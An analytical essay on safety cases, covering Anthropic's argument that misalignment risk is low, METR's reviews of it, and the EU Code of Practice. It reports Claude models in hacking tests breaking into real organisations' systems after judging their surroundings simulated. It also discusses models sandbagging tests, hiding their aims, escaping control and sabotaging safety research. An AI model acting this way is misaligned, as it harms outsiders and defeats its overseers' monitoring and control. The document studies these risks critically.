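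Her alternative is to look for the ways a system could be unsafe. Engineers start with a loss they want to prevent and work backwards to the designs, decisions and management failures that could cause it. They then change the system to block each path to that loss. In the Heron example, an engineer who has to show that the filters work will test them on dangerous requests and record a high score. If the same engineer, with the same information, has to find out how someone could reach Heron without a filter, she may well find the contractor platform.

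Other engineers share this worry about bias. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) writes that research has shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Leveson also wrote that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a bold statement. The higher rates are poor evidence against safety cases, because drilling at sea is dangerous anyway and British industries often adopted safety cases in response to disasters.

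### Whether safety cases improve decisions

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases work. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little serious research on whether the money and effort that go into a safety case would do more good elsewhere. The main study, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but so did some of the people who signed off on the Nimrod's. Habli and colleagues describe accounts of large projects that used safety cases as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

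In 2006 Greenwell, Knight and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on a survey of real ones. The Nimrod assessors committed a classic fallacy when they inferred that a danger didn't exist because it hadn't yet killed anyone. Research of this kind shows that a careful reader can find bad reasoning once it is written down, but it can't show whether the people who wrote it would have reasoned better or worse without a safety case.

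Directly testing whether safety cases prevent fatal accidents would be very hard because such accidents are rare. Suppose an aircraft fleet without a safety case averages one fatal accident every ten years, and a safety case halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would have to follow about 46 fleets with safety cases and 46 without for a decade. Companies also keep most safety cases confidential, and few managers would pay to assess the same system in two ways.

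Habli and colleagues therefore suggest studying intermediate steps, such as whether writing a safety case helps engineers understand the system's hazards better. For aircraft software, for example, they would compare a structured safety case with a detailed list of hazards and with the standard documents that regulators already accept. They think a more rigorous argument might make little difference for a familiar braking system but reduce accidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. If so, frontier AI should benefit more than most technologies, because so much about it is new. But this is a hypothesis, and they add that too much formal rigour could hide the uncertainties that are hardest to formalise.

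### What a written argument adds

Haddon-Cave severely criticised safety cases but still called them invaluable. An unwritten judgement can be just as biased as a safety case, and it gives a critic nothing specific to challenge. Whoever writes a safety case has to state her assumptions, so an independent reviewer can ask for the evidence behind each one. If she keeps a record of defeaters, the reviewer can also see which ones she answered and which she merely dismissed. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recommend adding separate arguments for why the main argument deserves confidence, for example why the engineers believe their list of hazards is complete.

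Nimrod formally had several of these protections, including an independent adviser and a list of open hazards. The gaps were visible to anyone who read the reports, but the people who approved the work did not read them carefully. A record of defeaters therefore needs a rule that nobody may approve the system while a serious defeater is open. The reviewer needs enough time and expertise to challenge the argument, and must be able to refuse approval without losing the next contract.

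Leveson's alternative doesn't remove the need for judgement either. A team under pressure can search for hazards half-heartedly. Even if the search is thorough, somebody has to decide when to stop and argue that the remaining risk of flying the aircraft is acceptable. The two methods work best in sequence, with the search first and the argument built on its results, which is how Feakins and colleagues describe good practice. The danger is that a company will write the argument first and then look for evidence to support it.

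### Safety cases for frontier AI

In early proposals, researchers applied safety cases to catastrophic risks from AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a developer write a safety case before a major decision, that an independent party review it, and that the board or a regulator then decide. The reviewer should presume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. According to Clymer and colleagues (2024), a developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would control it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it.

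Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case of the first kind. Its objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million a year. The developer argues that the system is below a set of capability limits, with an allowance for a year of improvements in how people use it. The developer must write a new case once progress exceeds that allowance.

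They offer this limit only as an illustration, but it is useful for comparison. Anthropic's published range for a pandemic from a novel biological weapon works out to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 a year, which is 50 to 20,000 times the limit. Even at the low end of that range, one model could meet the limit only if it accounted for less than 2% of the total risk. A developer that had to write down such a limit would find it much harder to describe a risk only as "low".

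This version of a safety case would do little to address the problems in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Buhl and colleagues say that developers could use the method for other risks, but they limit their own proposal to catastrophic ones. The argument also doesn't cover the benefits of a release or more cautious forms of release. A model could therefore pass even if it did moderate harm to millions of people and very little good.

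The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of 2025 is much broader. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues put an ethical argument at the top, based on four principles from medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. The developer has to show that the system brings benefits, and that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's freedom are fairly distributed among everyone affected. It must also show that no group bears only risk and that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. Arguments about the whole system in its setting and about the AI model itself come below the ethical argument.

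One of their medical examples shows how these levels connect. An AI system for treating sepsis recommended sudden large changes in the dose of a drug in 35% of cases, whereas doctors made such changes in 3%. These changes can seriously harm patients, so the researchers added a penalty for them in training, which reduced the figure to 8%. The doctors' figure served as a baseline, and identifying the hazard led directly to a change in design. A chatbot used for thousands of purposes has no equivalent baseline, and the BIG argument's section on general-purpose models mostly adapts Clymer and colleagues' structure.

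"The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases" also concedes that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. A developer could fill the benefits section with a list of good deeds, much as Anthropic did in its February 2026 determination. The BIG argument makes such a list easier to challenge, because the developer has to explain who benefits and who bears the risk, but it provides no common unit for comparing the benefits with the risks.

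Feakins and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. They object most to the focus on the moment of deployment. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't fail in tests. In their view, an AI developer should likewise explain how it chose its training data and methods to reduce a hazard, and keep the argument up to date until it retires the model. They also found an AI safety case that attached evidence directly to a claim, with no argument connecting the two.

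Feakins and colleagues also criticise the focus on catastrophic harms. Researchers know that a developer can accidentally train a model to pursue the wrong goal. Feakins and colleagues ask whether this counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides that. A definition that excludes smaller harms would exclude sycophancy, which may have the same cause as the larger ones.

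Their worked example nevertheless covers only two dangers, both catastrophic: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that deceives its developers about its aims. In a separate illustration, a developer uses human feedback to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone responsible for the risk may then accept that the training makes the model more sycophantic. The developer would at least have to record this trade between a tail risk and a diffuse harm, but the people who receive the flattery have no say in whether to accept it.

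They handle extreme risks less convincingly. They observe that even a negligible chance of human extinction might count as infinitely severe, and suggest that the British rule of reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable" eases the problem. But no finite sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the rule would require every precaution, including never releasing the model. The rule helps only if someone first puts a finite value on the loss.

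The critique also relies on established practice, whose value remains unproven. Habli, one of its three authors, earlier co-wrote the review that called the evidence for safety cases weak. But AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries, so they can hardly claim that record for a version that leaves out most of the work.

| Proposal | Benefits | Diffuse harms | Alternatives |
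|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues | Outside the argument | Possible in principle, outside the proposal's scope | Outside the argument |
| BIG argument | Inside, with their distribution | Inside, including psychological harm and inequality | Baselines in some examples, no required comparison of releases |
| Feakins and colleagues | Outside the argument | Discussed, but missing from the worked example | Further safety measures, no comparison of releases |

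If a safety case leaves out benefits, its reviewers can't excuse a gap in the argument because the product is useful. In the Nimrod's case, the need to keep aircraft flying contributed to the failure. A developer could keep benefits out of the safety review by writing two arguments, one for safety and one for the release as a whole, and giving them to different reviewers.

For Heron, the second argument would need a claim such as "releasing the model to the public, rather than only to vetted users, does enough extra good to justify the extra risk". The company would have to support this claim with an estimate of what the public gains in those six months. A reviewer could then record defeaters against the benefits as well, for example that most of Heron's users already get the same help from a rival's model.

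## Anthropic's argument that misalignment risk is low, and METR's reviews

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic published something close to a safety case about one danger, that its models might pursue harmful aims of their own. It made eight claims, gave evidence for each and listed reasons why the argument might be wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed this argument and several related ones since 2025. Twice in 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of a risk but found that Anthropic's reasons did not establish that rating.

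### What counts as misalignment

Anthropic applies the term "misaligned" to particular computations rather than to whole models. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave. The computation doesn't have to be observable, so scheming that the model never writes down counts as misaligned even if the model then gives a harmless answer, while an honest mistake does not.

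Mowshowitz likes the definition but worries about what it leaves out. He cites Nate Soares's point that a model might carelessly create other agents that do damage, without being misaligned itself. He also mentions the failures at OpenAI that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He saw most of the harm there as incidental, whereas Anthropic's argument concerns harm a model does on purpose.

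The argument is also limited to misalignment that could contribute to a catastrophe through one of eight pathways. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, tamper with the training data of later models, escape the company's control or undermine decisions in a major government. Anthropic then distinguishes three kinds:

- **Known misalignment** is any that Anthropic has reason to think probably exists, usually because staff have seen it.
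- **Unknown pervasive misalignment** would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it.
- **Unknown context-dependent misalignment** would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss.

Misalignment can be pervasive, as in a model that lies in every kind of work, or context-dependent, as in one that lies only to treaty negotiators. Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, because the context could be any situation in which the model has a lot to gain.

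### Eight claims and one formula

For each kind of misalignment, let *p* be the probability that it exists, *h* the expected catastrophic harm if it exists and nobody intervenes, and *u* the share of that harm that nobody prevents. The risk from each kind is *p* × *h* × *u*, and Anthropic adds the products for the three kinds. Two further claims cover what the sum omits. The table paraphrases all eight claims as Anthropic applied them to its most capable models in July, Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2.

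| Claim | Place in the formula | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Supports most of the other claims | Models do badly in tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | *h*, known | Observed misbehaviour served the assigned task and was not catastrophic |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | *p*, pervasive | Earlier models, experiments, training methods and alignment tests |
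| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | *p* × *h*, context-dependent | Similar to claim 3 but weaker, plus the models' limited abilities |
| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | *u*, known and context-dependent | A model would need many attempts, and staff would notice at least one |
| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | *u*, pervasive | Little beyond claim 1 |
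| 7. The eight pathways are sufficient | Harm by other routes | Staff looked for other routes |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Sabotage by people or AI | It would be difficult, and few people have a motive |

Covert capabilities are the abilities a model would need to undermine its overseers without being detected. Mowshowitz thinks current models probably lack them, though he is sceptical of the evidence, which comes mostly from tests. A model that could hide its abilities might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Anthropic's evidence that its models lack covert capabilities therefore depends partly on the models having tried their best on the tests.

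For known misalignment, *p* is high because staff have already seen examples, so Anthropic's argument depends on the harm being small and on somebody stopping it. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic does not claim that the harm would be small, and thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent that harm. This part of the argument therefore depends almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely.

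Anthropic concludes from four lines of evidence that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, did not show it, and Anthropic's tests before release did not find it. From these two, Anthropic judges pervasive misalignment "unlikely". When researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results were not subtle, and Anthropic thinks its own training is somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden pervasive misalignment. From these two, it judges pervasive misalignment "somewhat unlikely".

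Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose each of the four is three times as likely to turn out well if the model is not pervasively misaligned as if it is. Together they cut the odds of pervasive misalignment by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. But if a model good at hiding its aims would pass all four, the last three add little, and the odds fall by not much more than a factor of three.

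### When one mistake breaks several claims

In an invented example, a company estimates a 5% chance that its model has a certain kind of misalignment. It estimates that this misalignment would cause an average of 1,000 units of harm if nobody intervened, and that 10% of that harm would not be prevented. If the three factors are independent, the risk is 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.10 = 5 units.

Now suppose all three depend on whether the model can act covertly, and there is a 10% chance that it can. Such a model could have passed the tests while misaligned, could do more damage, and would be harder to stop. The averages in the table match the company's estimates exactly.

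| | Cannot act covertly (90%) | Can act covertly (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| Harm if nobody intervenes | 500 | 5,500 | 1,000 |
| Share not prevented | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| Risk | 0.2 | 1,443 | 144.5 |

The correct figure is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1,443, or about 144.5 units, which is 29 times the company's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the company is wrong about covert abilities.

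The formula works only if each factor is conditional on the earlier ones, as with the steps in Anthropic's pandemic estimate. The company would then use a harm of 3,700 units and an unprevented share of 78%, instead of 1,000 and 10%.

The example also suggests that safety work would do the most good by seeking evidence on whether the model can act covertly. Evidence that halved the chance of covert abilities, from 10% to 5%, would remove 72 units of risk, while halving the unprevented share for a model that cannot act covertly, from 2% to 1%, would remove less than a tenth of a unit.

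Anthropic acknowledges in section 2.21 of the August report, according to Mowshowitz, that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. It also lists that possibility first among the limitations of its argument. But it rates each factor in words and does not give a probability that the models have such capabilities, so readers cannot tell how much this dependence adds to the risk.

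### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February and again in April, when it added that it would have to speed up work on mitigations to keep risks low. In August it said its claims probably still supported "very low", but that it had chosen "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic could not consistently rate the overall risk "very low", because it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium", although he still thinks a near-term catastrophe is unlikely.

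The incidents happened during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but they had a real internet connection by mistake and broke into other organisations' systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published at the end of August, attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in documents it published with earlier models. The incidents were therefore a case of known misalignment harming outsiders, though not catastrophically.

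The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities, but weakens its claim that someone will notice visible misbehaviour. In one case, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then concluded that they were simulated. This reasoning was visible in the transcript, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the incidents. However, the office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that an incident in April had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began looking only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

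A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found it while gathering transcripts to share with METR, after their first search had missed a set of transcripts. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which is fairly good evidence that such incidents are rare. All four incidents also occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, whereas the claims about prevention mainly concern work inside Anthropic. Still, Anthropic went months without noticing the behaviour, even though its models made no effort to hide it.

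When Anthropic published the August report, it had not yet reviewed another set of transcripts. They came from a hacking exercise on a simulated network, for which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published this assessment on October 23, more than two months after it had rated the expected harm from known misalignment low.

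### METR's early reviews

In a pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR (2025) read drafts with and without redactions, asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation, and agreed with the conclusion. Both organisations revised their texts several times during this process. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text, and also used its own measurements of the model's abilities.

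In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees, and METR thought the sample was too small, the possible answers too coarse and the framing poor. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

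A sample of 16 would prove little even without these flaws. If all 16 had given the reassuring answer, up to 17% of similar employees could still disagree, at 95% confidence. METR also said Anthropic's reasoning overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the rating if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It accepted the rating because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic made its determination in February without this evidence.

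Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the February report, and METR assessed those changes in an updated review. METR had recommended better surveys and other kinds of evidence, and the August report had more evidence from sources other than surveys. One new test, CoBench, measures how many past research problems at Anthropic a model can diagnose correctly. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

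### Agreement for a reason that may not last

On October 20, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of the eight claims. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

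METR's more serious criticism was that it was not confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A finding of low risk is informative only to the extent that the same method would have found high risk if it were present. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that an assessment returns "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low and 60% of cases where it is high. A "low" result then reduces the 10% chance only to 6.6%. If the assessment returned "low" in just 5% of high-risk cases, the same result would reduce the chance to 0.6%.

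An argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities can also go out of date quickly. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. On a set of mostly software tasks, that length now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 in the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports. These tasks do not measure the ability to deceive overseers, but assuming that this ability is not improving would be optimistic.

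METR's October review covered models from July, and Anthropic had released newer ones by then. Showing that a model has limited capabilities is also becoming harder. Axios quotes Anthropic as admitting that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements.

### The November review of automated research

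METR had much better access for its next review, published on November 5. It read a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A model crosses this threshold if AI has made progress at least twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed up research.

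*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's accompanying estimate that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the increase. If AI accounts for 70% of it, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the earlier rate, just below the threshold. At the ends of METR's range, the figure would be 1.2 or 2.4 times. AI was probably helping somewhat before October 2025, which would make the true increase larger. However, the estimate describes the situation in October, three months after the period that Anthropic's report covers.

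METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check little of METR's assessment. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That worry is reasonable, since Anthropic itself counts acceleration among the possible harms of its work. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

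### How independent METR is

METR's access and Anthropic's control over the text differed from one publication to the next in the autumn of 2026.

| METR publication | What METR could examine | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of tests on Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it |
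| Review of the misalignment argument (October) | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| Assessment of automated research (November) | The private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |

For the September summary, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and approved the final wording. In October, it made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions. The November terms gave METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers can at least learn that material is missing, which a veto could have prevented.

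Reports that draw on sensitive evidence are not always heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger of AI agents operating without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies had removed information important to the report's conclusions.

In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Anthropic began embedding them in October. Their job is to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both training and finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

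Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this comparison is badly wrong. Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot dismiss them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

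A further complaint concerns METR's funding. METR accepts no money from AI companies for its work, but it accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. It also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges traces that money to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

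Several of METR's reviews have been quite harsh, which one would not expect if these ties made it lenient. METR said publicly that the February evidence was inadequate, that the August argument could not confidently rule out misalignment, and that Anthropic might have missed its own warning threshold. Preparing material for METR also led Anthropic to discover the fourth hacking incident. METR has already been a far more careful reviewer than QinetiQ was for the Nimrod.

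METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating in 2025 and again in May, October and November 2026. The ratings may have been right each time, but nobody yet knows whether METR is independent enough to reject one when doing so might delay an important model.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because even an impartial METR could not stop a release. Anthropic has strengthened one part of the process. It says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers for its Risk Reports. But the company's ban on reviewers' financial interests does not cover their friendships or indirect funding. A contract that guaranteed access for a fixed term would answer some of the criticism, but only a government could give evaluators the powers of a bank supervisor.

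### What the eight claims exposed

Because Anthropic gave an argument that misalignment risk was low instead of merely stating it, a critic can see which claims the hacking incidents affect. They weaken the claim that somebody would notice repeated misbehaviour but leave the claim about covert abilities more or less intact. Mowshowitz could likewise object specifically to the claim that eight pathways are sufficient. Anthropic prepared for those eight because it had thought of them, so its preparations are poor evidence about a danger it has not imagined.

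He ended up less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected better arguments. That is a point in favour of publishing them, since if Anthropic had only said that the risk was low, he could have kept assuming it had stronger reasons than it did.

The argument's structure revealed less about the quality of the evidence. The public report argued that Anthropic would probably prevent harm, but METR saw withheld examples that made the monitoring look weaker. A detailed argument can make readers overconfident if the worst evidence against it is confidential. Anthropic included a review of its argument by Claude, which raised some doubts about the alignment tests. But if the claim about covert abilities were false, nobody could rely on that review either.

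Anthropic also did not specify what it would do if a claim failed. It wrote that it believed the danger of a model planting flaws in code to help a later model should be possible to mitigate, and that it would invest the necessary resources "if required". Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to say when mitigation would be required and what it would involve, and to commit to doing it.

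## Which risks a developer may accept under the EU Code of Practice

Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, a developer writes down the conditions for accepting a risk, called risk acceptance criteria, before it assesses a particular model. This is roughly the kind of advance commitment that Anthropic's argument about misalignment lacked. The developer then compares the model's risk with a limit, whereas Anthropic, in its risk-benefit determinations, compares it with the good the company does.

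The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Code of Practice supplies details that the Act leaves open. Thirteen scientists led the drafting, which took eleven months and involved more than 1,000 participants (Soder and Prović, 2025, *From Code to Compliance*). Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Mistral signed early. A developer that doesn't sign may comply with the Act in some other way, but it may then face closer scrutiny. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such risk. The drafters had 5 to 15 companies in mind, but about 33 models were already above that threshold in July 2025.

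### From a list of risks to a decision

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the official text, describes a process with five main steps:

1. The developer identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, and write scenarios for how each could come about.
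2. It analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, modelling the paths to harm and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or just a word, such as "moderate".
3. It compares each risk, and the overall risk, with its acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks these must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
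4. It allows a safety margin, because the model may improve later, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and somebody may get around the safeguards or switch them off.
5. It decides whether to proceed. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

Under Commitment 4, a developer may develop, release or use a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Before the model goes on the market, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision to proceed and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

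The size of the safety margin can decide whether a developer restricts a model. Suppose a company promises to offer a model only to vetted users if it scores 80% or more on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and a new model scores 73%. If the company's past tests understated models' abilities by about five points, and better prompting usually adds another four within a year, the company should treat the score as 82% and restrict the model. With a margin of only four points, it would treat the score as 77% and release the model to everyone. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size.

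When a model reaches a tier, the developer needs stronger safeguards, and if that tier is the highest, the developer also has to define a new one above it. The Code doesn't require any tier at which the developer must stop for good.

### Where benefits and proportionality come in

None of the five steps requires a developer to assess a model's benefits. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and the developer must explain in its report to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable, but not what anyone gains by accepting them. However, in the recitals, the principles at the start of the chapter, signatories agree that good safeguards are precise, for example by reducing biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. A developer can therefore consider benefits when it chooses between safeguards.

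A developer could probably consider a model's benefits when it sets its limits on acceptable risk, because the Code lets each developer choose its own criteria as long as it can justify them. But the Code does not let a developer proceed with a model that fails those criteria, however large its benefits. Anthropic's conclusion that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" would not be a sufficient reason to proceed under the Code.

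Under the recital on proportionality, assessment and mitigation, and especially the detail of the paperwork, should be proportionate to the systemic risks. The Code has no similar rule requiring risks to be proportionate to benefits. Another recital invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. In practice, this means only that developers identifying risks should consider how quickly people are adopting models and how quickly the models are improving.

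The Code relaxes some duties based on comparisons with other models. A developer need not protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little. Some other duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access, don't apply to a model that is about as safe as a suitable reference model. But a model that was on the market before the chapter came out can qualify as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, if it meets some further conditions.

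### How fundamental rights left the core list

The four compulsory risks do not include discrimination, loss of privacy or damage to public mental health. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) made the assessment of various risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, though the drafters presented it mainly as a clearer and simpler version of the second draft.

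Eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, seven for the European Parliament and one for the Council of member states, protested to the Commission that a code of practice could not narrow a law that legislators had passed. They had agreed that systemic risks include risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. They thought the drafters had confused the question of which risks to assess with that of which models need extra oversight, which the Act decides by a model's capabilities or reach. Once a model qualifies, they argued, its developer must assess all the systemic risks it poses, whether or not they come from its most advanced abilities.

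The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter read the Act differently. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, they say the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond the current frontier. The definition partly supports both readings, because it mentions high-impact capabilities as well as fundamental rights.

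The final Code is a compromise. Signatories must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples that include public mental health, discrimination and democratic processes. However, the developer judges whether a risk has the essential characteristics of a systemic risk, which are that it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

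An update like OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o could easily go unassessed under this test. Weak models flatter people too, so a developer could conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and assess it no further, even though the update reached hundreds of millions of people and the Code treats the number of users as a source of risk. The compulsory category of harmful manipulation might not cover the update either, because it concerns the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, and OpenAI's model flattered people without any evident strategy. A cautious developer could reply that more capable models flatter more persuasively, and the Code's text doesn't settle the matter.

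The AI Office may expect developers to consider more than the four compulsory risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (August 2026) named threats to fundamental rights alongside those four.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require safeguards, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

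Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may require safeguards against a systemic risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may request that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled without meeting that condition, as long as the request is necessary and appropriate.

All these powers enforce the Act rather than the Code. A developer that has not signed the Code must still comply with the Act, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

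The Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred initial tool, but on August 24 it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office is also short-staffed. Stan (2026) counted 36 staff in its evaluation unit (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the chairs had wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100.

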